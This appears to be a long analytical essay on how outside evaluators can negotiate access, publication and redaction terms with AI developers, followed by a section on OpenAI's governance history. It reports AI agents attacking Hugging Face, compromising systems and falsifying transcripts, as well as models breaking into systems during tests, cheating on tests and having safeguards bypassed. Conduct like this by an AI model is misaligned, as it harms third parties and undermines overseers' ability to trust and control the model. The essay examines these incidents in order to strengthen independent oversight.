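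Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger reached a more favourable view of contracts in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002). They surveyed managers whose companies had outsourced computing and other information services. Companies with more detailed, customised contracts also tended to have more open and cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and managers were more satisfied when they had both the contract and the relationship. Negotiating the details may help each side understand what the other expects, and clear penalties reduce the temptation to cheat. Goodwill helps them deal with whatever the contract left out.

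The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they involved strangers who played short games and suddenly lost their contracts. Poppo and Zenger studied real businesses, but companies that already trusted each other may have found it easier to write detailed contracts. The results are compatible if a contract protects the parties while it lasts, but they learn little from it about how the other would behave without it.

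The type of clause may matter too. Malhotra and Fabrice Lumineau (2011) examined 102 disputes between companies. Clauses meant to control the other side were associated with less trust in its goodwill. Clauses that helped the two sides coordinate were associated with more trust in the other side's competence and a greater willingness to keep working together.

An evaluator should put essential terms, such as its access dates and its right to publish, into a binding contract. It can leave smaller matters to informal promises, such as how quickly the developer's engineers will answer questions. If they answer promptly, the evaluator gains some evidence that the developer keeps promises even when nothing forces it to, which it could not learn from the developer's compliance with a contract.

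### Contracts between AI agents

Experiments in July 2026 suggest that contracts may be especially valuable to the weaker side. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played a game on a board of 16 coloured squares. Each agent had to reach a goal, and each move used up a chip that matched the square's colour. Because the agents started with different colours, they often needed each other's chips. They could promise to spend their own chips on each other's later moves, but without a contract they could break those promises. On average they broke 32% of them, though the rate ranged from 1% for one model to 94% for another.

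The researchers then let the agents negotiate contracts before they moved. In the most successful type of contract, the agents agreed on which squares each would pay for, and a separate AI model turned the agreement into a form a computer could enforce. An agent that could not make a payment it owed scored zero. When both agents needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and an AI judge interpreted it during play, both reached the goal in only 46% of games. These agents proposed fewer additional trades, often because they wrongly believed the contract already gave them everything they needed.

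On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone but the other could not. The enforceable contracts over squares raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Contracts over how to share the points for finishing were less even. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one agent received any points from the other. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Contracts can therefore make an unequal bargain enforceable, and the weaker side may do better by contracting for specific help than for a share of the proceeds.

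These results apply most directly to people who let AI agents negotiate for them, and are only suggestive about negotiations between people. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, always against copies of themselves, and five of them played each board only once under each type of contract. The games were also one-shot, so the agents had no reputation to protect and no chance to build trust. Contracts were enforced automatically, whereas an evaluator may have to pay lawyers and wait months for a court ruling.

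The stronger agents also seem to have bargained badly. They often agreed to pay for as many squares as the weaker agents did, perhaps because they couldn't work out how to use their advantage. A developer's lawyers are less likely to overlook an advantage. They would probably ask what the company gains from the contract, and an evaluator would need a good answer before the lawyers would agree to sign.

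## Contract terms for outside evaluators and research partners

An evaluator explaining what a developer gains from a contract can point out that preparing records for an outside reader can reveal problems the developer missed, as it did at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

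A developer can run its own tests, but it also wants the public to believe any good news about its models. Readers will trust an outsider's favourable report only if they think the outsider could have published an unfavourable one. Clauses that protect an evaluator's independence therefore also help the developer earn that trust, and the evaluator can argue for them on those grounds.

### OpenAI's standard terms

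OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work the tester creates with them, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for most information but lasts indefinitely for trade secrets.

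Read literally, these terms let OpenAI block a report because it dislikes the conclusion, and stop the tester from explaining why no report appeared. OpenAI says it reviews reports only for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists several reports that testers published after such a review, and it made some of the terms public by printing the excerpts. It also offers to pay every tester and says payment never depends on the results.

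METR worked under similar terms in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) said it had an "informal understanding" that these teams would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. The published report included the unflattering finding that the model cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. But METR also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". It still thought the arrangement was a good way to try out evaluations before adding formal rules.

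If a developer has the right to block reports, readers have to allow for missing ones even if the developer never uses that right. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious problem in 30, and developers block half of the critical reports. The public sees 85 reports, of which only 15, or 18%, are critical. If evaluators are free to announce that a developer blocked a report, the public will also know that 15 are missing and suspect the worst about them, so blocking gains a developer very little. A developer that never intends to block anything loses nothing by granting this freedom, so an evaluator should be wary of one that refuses.

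### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was under contract to METR.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

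The agreement left out three topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and plans for preventing another attack.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. According to OpenAI, related misconduct had occurred in training since May, and agents continued to compromise the company's systems after July 13. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems then, and July 13 because the attack on Hugging Face had effectively ended. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date.

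The outside researchers were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. To find out how much was missing, they later took a random sample of the agents' messages to one another and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the agent responsible for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

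The investigators had offered to publish anyway, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI instead invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, and on the last visit gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, which brought the number they had seen to about 1,300. When they repeated their check on 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. In the fuller set, they also found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, which they had missed before. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could publish the scope and terms of their work. This probably helped them get the data, because the alternative was a report that described how much they hadn't seen.

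METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. The three investigators needed the models because many transcripts were far too long for them to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

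OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report. At the top of the public report, METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts in response to OpenAI's comments. In June, by contrast, METR had said that it made no changes of tone.

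METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI didn't have to threaten them to have this effect, because they would need its cooperation again.

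The investigators nevertheless thought the exercise had set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions readily and let them interview nine of its researchers in some depth.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) was more critical. In a September 9 letter to Sam Altman, he cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access. He also pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested.

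Citing a post by Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, Blumenthal also said safety researchers had warned that technical changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat this kind of investigation. A right to read a model's reasoning is worth much less if the developer builds later models whose reasoning nobody can read.

The investigators' own report supports the complaint about scope, because it lists the exclusions and confirms that nearly all the data came from one week. The record on access is more favourable to OpenAI, which at first declined to assemble the broader data the investigators proposed, saying it would take too long, but later supplied most of it. None of this suggests that the investigators' answers to the seven questions were wrong. But a reader who saw only that OpenAI had allowed an "independent investigation" would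 probably have assumed that the investigators chose what to investigate.

American air accident investigators have much more power. The National Transportation Safety Board decides the scope of its own inquiries and can subpoena records. Airlines and manufacturers supply expertise, but they can't veto the final report.

### What evaluators obtained afterwards

METR's other work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. Its pilot Frontier Risk Report in May used a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated some of its answers for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June. Written answers won't reveal a problem that nobody asked about. METR had more access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned an Anthropic report from February. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered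 more than two dozen of its questions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under weaker terms in October when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, even though they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had begun work before Anthropic promised independent evaluators better access, and they expected different terms in future.

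Those terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied its private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

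OpenAI moved in the same direction but did not go as far as it had promised. In September, Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce also test AI models, while Goodfire studies how they work internally.

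Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought looked much like contract work.

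Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more, which OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

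Transluce itself wrote that this was "not comparable" to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, similarly objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

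Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to offer them, but noticed that the company presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Starting small is reasonable when neither side has done this before. But the only published plan for broader access is an agreement that OpenAI and Transluce "intend" to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with the details still open. Until OpenAI gives a date and a list of systems, outsiders should regard Altman's promise as unfulfilled.

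| Engagement | What the evaluator could examine | Developer's power over the report | What the evaluator could reveal about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | Approval of the whole post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Wijk and colleagues, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Redaction of anything non-public | Scope, terms and whether important redactions remained |
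| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction of any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research, November | The private report and extensive other data | Redaction of anything non-public | Whether Anthropic used the right and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce, from December | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models | Refused requests and any meaningful effect on its conclusions |

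### Redrafting the agreement: scope, access and time

The following clauses would have strengthened OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators. Several are based on terms that evaluators later obtained. The numbers of days are suggestions.

If the scope clause is weak, the developer chooses the questions and dates, so it can get an accurate report that covers only the least embarrassing part of an incident. The evaluator may have to accept a starting list, but the contract should let it follow the evidence beyond that list.

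> Scope. The evaluator will answer the questions in the attached list. It may also investigate any earlier or later event it reasonably believes is related to those questions. If the developer refuses, the evaluator may publish the refusal.

A weak data clause requires the developer to share "relevant" records but lets it choose which ones qualify. The investigators' first 285 transcripts might have counted as relevant. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their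 training data.

> **Access.** The developer will preserve all records and models connected with the incident. It will select data using a search rule both parties have agreed on, and help the evaluator check a random sample for gaps. The evaluator may run these models under secure conditions and analyse the data with any AI model it chooses.

The last sentence would have let METR check GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts with a model from another company. OpenAI might object to showing its data to a rival's system, but the parties could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's computers.

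A weak time clause starts counting the evaluator's days before the data arrives. The Hugging Face investigators received the full record of the agents' messages late on July 31, which should have been their final day. Time can also run out after the evaluator finds a problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the repair.

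> The evaluator has 20 working days from the day it receives the agreed data. If the developer changes a model or safeguard because of a finding, the evaluator has five more days to test the final version before release.

### Payment, funding and the FrontierMath case

A weak payment clause lets the developer decide after seeing the results whether to pay or to renew the contract. OpenAI rules out deciding on payment this way, but no published term guarantees that a critical evaluator will be invited back. METR can afford to decline fees because it raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its August 2026 announcement. A smaller evaluator that needs the fee could ask the developer to pay it in full in advance to a third party, which would release it when the work is done.

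Free computing credits also give the developer some control, because it sets the rate limit on their use. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold between their first visit and their last, which they found very helpful. A contract that provides $400,000 in credits but no minimum rate limit could leave investigators unable to spend the credits before their time runs out.

> **Payment.** The developer will deposit any fee with a third party in advance and provide the stated computing credits at the stated speed. Neither payment nor future access will depend on the findings.

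An evaluator that can't say who is paying for its work puts its reputation at risk. This happened to the research organisation Epoch AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard original mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned the problems, but the contract stopped Epoch from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

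After critics raised the matter in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that its promise not to train its models on them was only a "verbal agreement". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

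The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it that April. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the public model differed from the one announced in December, probably used less computing power and was tested on a somewhat different set of problems. But with no written promise and no right to inspect the training data, Epoch couldn't prove that OpenAI had kept its promise either, so leaving it out of the contract hurt OpenAI too.

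METR's informal understanding with OpenAI in June 2026 had the same weakness. The officials who agreed to check only for confidential information might leave, and the contract would let their successors block much more.

> **Funding and other promises.** From the day of signing, either party may disclose who funds the work, who owns the results and who can see them. The developer will not train models on the evaluator's tests, and will let the evaluator check this. Any promise outside this document must be in writing, and either party may publish it.

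### Publication and redaction

If a publication clause requires the developer's approval but sets no deadline, the developer can block a report by never replying. A stronger clause lets the evaluator decide what to publish and gives the developer a fixed period to correct errors and request redactions.

Developers have one good reason to want publication delayed: a report may describe a weakness that criminals could use before anyone has fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, often of 90 days, but they usually set the limit themselves. A delay without a limit gives the developer a reason to fix the weakness slowly.

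Transluce's contract has a different gap. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so if OpenAI kept a troubling model off the market, the public would never read the findings. A developer has a stronger claim to secrecy about a product it hasn't launched, but an unreleased model can still do harm. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

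> **Publication.** The evaluator decides what to publish, including about models used only inside the company. It will give the developer 14 days to comment before publishing, and silence counts as consent. The developer may delay publication of details of an unfixed security weakness for up to 90 days. Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator from reporting a serious danger to a public authority.

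A redaction clause that covers "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to learn. Apollo obtained a better clause from OpenAI. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Even so, a developer could claim that an embarrassing fact is also a trade secret, so the contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction.

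> **Redaction.** The developer may redact only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. It must mark each redaction and give the reason for it. The evaluator may state what kind of information is missing and whether its conclusions depend on that information.

The METR and Redwood investigators settled redactions by negotiating the wording with OpenAI, and stated at the top of the report whether anything important remained unresolved. If the parties disagree and the contract names nobody to decide, the developer decides, because it has the legal right to redact. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, including facts that managers might prefer to keep from it. But its members still belong to the organisation whose secrets are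 at stake, so someone outside it should make the final decision.

> Disputes. An arbitrator named in this agreement will decide any dispute about redactions within ten working days. The developer must show that a permitted ground applies. If the developer fails to do so, the evaluator may publish the passage.

An arbitrator would need technical knowledge and permission to see confidential material, so the parties should appoint one before the work begins. They are also more likely to agree on someone fair then, because neither side yet knows which passages they will dispute.

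### Contact with staff and termination

Employees can tell an evaluator what it has failed to ask about. A weak clause lets the developer choose the employees and sit in on the conversations. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation.

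Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That makes it harder for OpenAI to use the rule to hide an inconvenient fact.

> Any employee may speak to the evaluator in private, and the developer will tell all staff this in writing. The developer will not penalise anyone for speaking to the evaluator in good faith. The evaluator will protect the identities of employees who speak to it, and will give the developer five days to respond to any factual claim before publishing it.

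The developer will usually want some say over the evaluator's staff too. OpenAI may reject individual Transluce employees because of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This is reasonable as long as OpenAI has to state which reason applies, since otherwise it could exclude the team's most critical researcher.

A developer that can end the agreement at any time can do so on the day the evaluator finds something serious. The confidentiality clause normally survives termination, so the evaluator might lose its access but still be bound to silence. A developer acting in bad faith could also keep the notes and drafts that evaluators write while at the company. The Hugging Face investigators wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI in late July, but the company sent it to their own accounts the morning after they left.

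> Termination. The developer may end this agreement early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, which it must describe in writing. The evaluator may keep a secure copy of its notes, finish its report from the evidence it already has, and announce that the developer ended the work.

An evaluator is unlikely to win all ten clauses from a developer that could invite someone else. It should insist first on the right to describe the terms and every refusal. OpenAI has already granted versions of that right to METR, Apollo and Transluce, so a developer would struggle to call it unreasonable. The right also makes concessions on other clauses less dangerous, because readers can take them into account.

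### Researchers without a contract

Many researchers test public models without negotiating, so they have to accept the developer's terms of service, which often forbid trying to defeat safeguards, even though a useful test requires it. The developer can close their accounts, and researchers in the United States may also worry about laws against computer intrusion and the circumvention of copyright protections.

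In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two safe harbours, and hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test the company's systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this work, or at least to give them an independent way to appeal. It matters because losing access to the model stops the research even if the company never sues.

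Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. The proposal tries to prevent this by protecting only people who report weaknesses responsibly, avoid harming users and respect privacy. Universities or other trusted bodies could also vouch for researchers in advance. This would help companies tell researchers from criminals, but it might leave out researchers without an institutional affiliation.

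Governments have given limited help. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer intrusion, but this doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for problems such as bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It concluded that the researchers' main difficulties came from the companies' terms and account rules, not from the copyright provision at issue, so the companies would have to change those terms and rules. In January 2026 the security firm HackerOne published standard wording that a company can adopt to authorise good-faith AI testing and promise not to take legal action over it.

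### Proposals for auditing standards

Evaluators who want to agree on minimum terms can start from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so that readers can compare them with the standard.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues made a more ambitious proposal that described four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Under this scheme, readers could tell whether a company's "audit" was a two-day visit or a year of unrestricted inspection.

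Legislators could require independent audits. Blumenthal argues that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for such a requirement, which he says his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create. A legal duty would remove the pressure that METR's investigators described, because a developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing further audits.

Cotra, one of those investigators, doubts that audits can do what people now expect of them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that an auditor needs a clear claim to check and a reliable way to check it. AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a company's safety tests because its training taught it to pass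 them. An auditor who certifies such a model offers a personal judgement that nobody else can examine.

Brundage and his colleagues could rightly reply that auditors can already check more ordinary matters, such as whether a company follows its own security rules, and that methods improve with practice, but this doesn't answer Cotra's point about the largest risks. For those risks, an evaluator should give up a prominent verdict before it gives up the right to publish its evidence. Other researchers can't test a statement that a model is safe, but they can reanalyse 1,300 transcripts, or even 30 quotations, and may notice something that three people with six days on site missed.

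## Making promises about mission and control enforceable

An evaluator's contract usually covers a few weeks or months, so its drafters can foresee most of the likely disputes. But a promise about a company's mission may have to last for decades, through new products, new investors and changes of management. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Donors gave money and researchers joined partly because of that promise. OpenAI is now preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone's ability to hold it to the promise depended less on the wording than on who had the right to interpret and change it.

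### Deciding the cases nobody foresaw

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning something largely means having the right to decide whatever contracts leave open, and Hart and John Moore developed the theory in 1990. This right matters because a party that expects the owner to reopen the terms later will invest less in a project, even if both sides would gain from it. Control should therefore go to the party whose investment matters most to the project's success, although this leaves the other party more exposed.

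Suppose a foundation pays a laboratory $30 million in advance for research, exactly enough to cover the laboratory's costs. The foundation values publication of the results at $50 million, so it expects to gain $20 million. The contract requires the laboratory to use the results "for the public benefit" but doesn't mention licences. When the work is done, a company offers the laboratory $20 million for exclusive rights, which would prevent publication. The laboratory argues that the money would pay for more research, which would also benefit the public, and asks what the foundation will offer instead.

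If the laboratory controls the results, its fallback is the company's $20 million. The foundation's fallback is zero, because it can't recover the $30 million it has already spent. Publication is worth $30 million more than the two fallbacks combined. If the two sides follow Nash's rule and split that gain evenly, the foundation pays the laboratory another $35 million to publish, bringing its total spending to $65 million for something worth $50 million. Paying is still sensible, because it limits the foundation's loss to $15 million instead of $30 million. But a foundation that foresaw this hold-up would not have funded the research.

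If the foundation controls the results, it can publish them or agree to a better use. If the company offers $80 million, both sides can gain from the sale, but the laboratory has to share the price to get the foundation's consent. The table shows the foundation's overall gain or loss.

| Company's offer | Laboratory controls the results | Foundation controls the results |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | −$15 million | +$20 million |
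| $80 million | −$30 million | +$35 million |

DeepMind's founders had a similar problem with control. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board. They then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had lost their leverage when they sold the company.

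A promise to benefit humanity is even easier to reopen. The foundation in the example can at least pay the laboratory to publish, but humanity can't negotiate, so someone has to hold control rights on its behalf.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced at its founding that it aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Its backers pledged $1 billion. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

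OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in 2017 OpenAI's founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of OpenAI, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved any profit above the cap for the non-profit, which would also govern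 any AGI.

OpenAI could reasonably say that this kept the promise, because a charity that couldn't afford chips would have had little influence on AI. Its critics could reasonably object that investors would now expect a return. The 2015 announcement didn't settle whether a non-profit with this goal could own a company with investors, so the directors decided.

### A board seat for $30 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would revise Anthropic's safety policy in 2026, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the research the grant would fund. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers.

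The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, so some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, but Hoffman saw the low price as a warning. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else from the deal, and he thought this was the approval of a leading safety funder.

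Later figures weaken this argument. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations OpenAI received, and OpenAI needed the money much more than Hoffman could have known. Open Philanthropy would also have had more leverage than it seemed to. But it announced no condition about OpenAI's future structure, and its board seat carried one vote and no veto. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary.

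Open Philanthropy could reply that a director's influence often leaves no public trace, and that Karnofsky may have thought the subsidiary was a good idea. He left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and in 2023 she took part in its decision to remove Sam Altman as CEO.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members and the legal power to dismiss the chief executive of the whole enterprise. On November 17 four members, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman from that position. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave the public almost no details.

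Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

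The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. The board had formal authority over OpenAI's code, models and name, but these were worth far less without staff and chips, and it couldn't force employees to work or Microsoft to prefer it to Altman. If they reached no agreement, Altman could go to a well-funded laboratory at Microsoft, while the board would be left with a company that had almost no employees. The Superalignment team had the same problem on a smaller scale because other executives controlled the chips it had been counting on.

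People still disagree about whether the directors were right to remove Altman. OpenAI's reconstituted board approved the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in 2024 the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board and misrepresented events. According to The Next Web, Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, and Altman acknowledged that he had "told the occasional lie".

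If Altman had deceived the board, his return defeated the kind of oversight the non-profit existed to provide; otherwise, the employees corrected a serious mistake. Their revolt would probably have succeeded either way, because most of them had little evidence about what had happened in the boardroom.

Directors who may need to use such a power should find out beforehand who would leave, who supplies the computers and who could run the company the next day. They should also prepare an explanation that they can publish within hours. The directors of 2023 asked employees to trust them over a popular chief executive but gave very little explanation.

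### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of unjustly enriching themselves and breaching a charitable trust (a legal duty to use assets for a charitable purpose). He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), he also asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, though The Next Web put the amount at up to $134 billion.

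OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that his donations had no conditions attached. They said he sued to damage a competitor after launching his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

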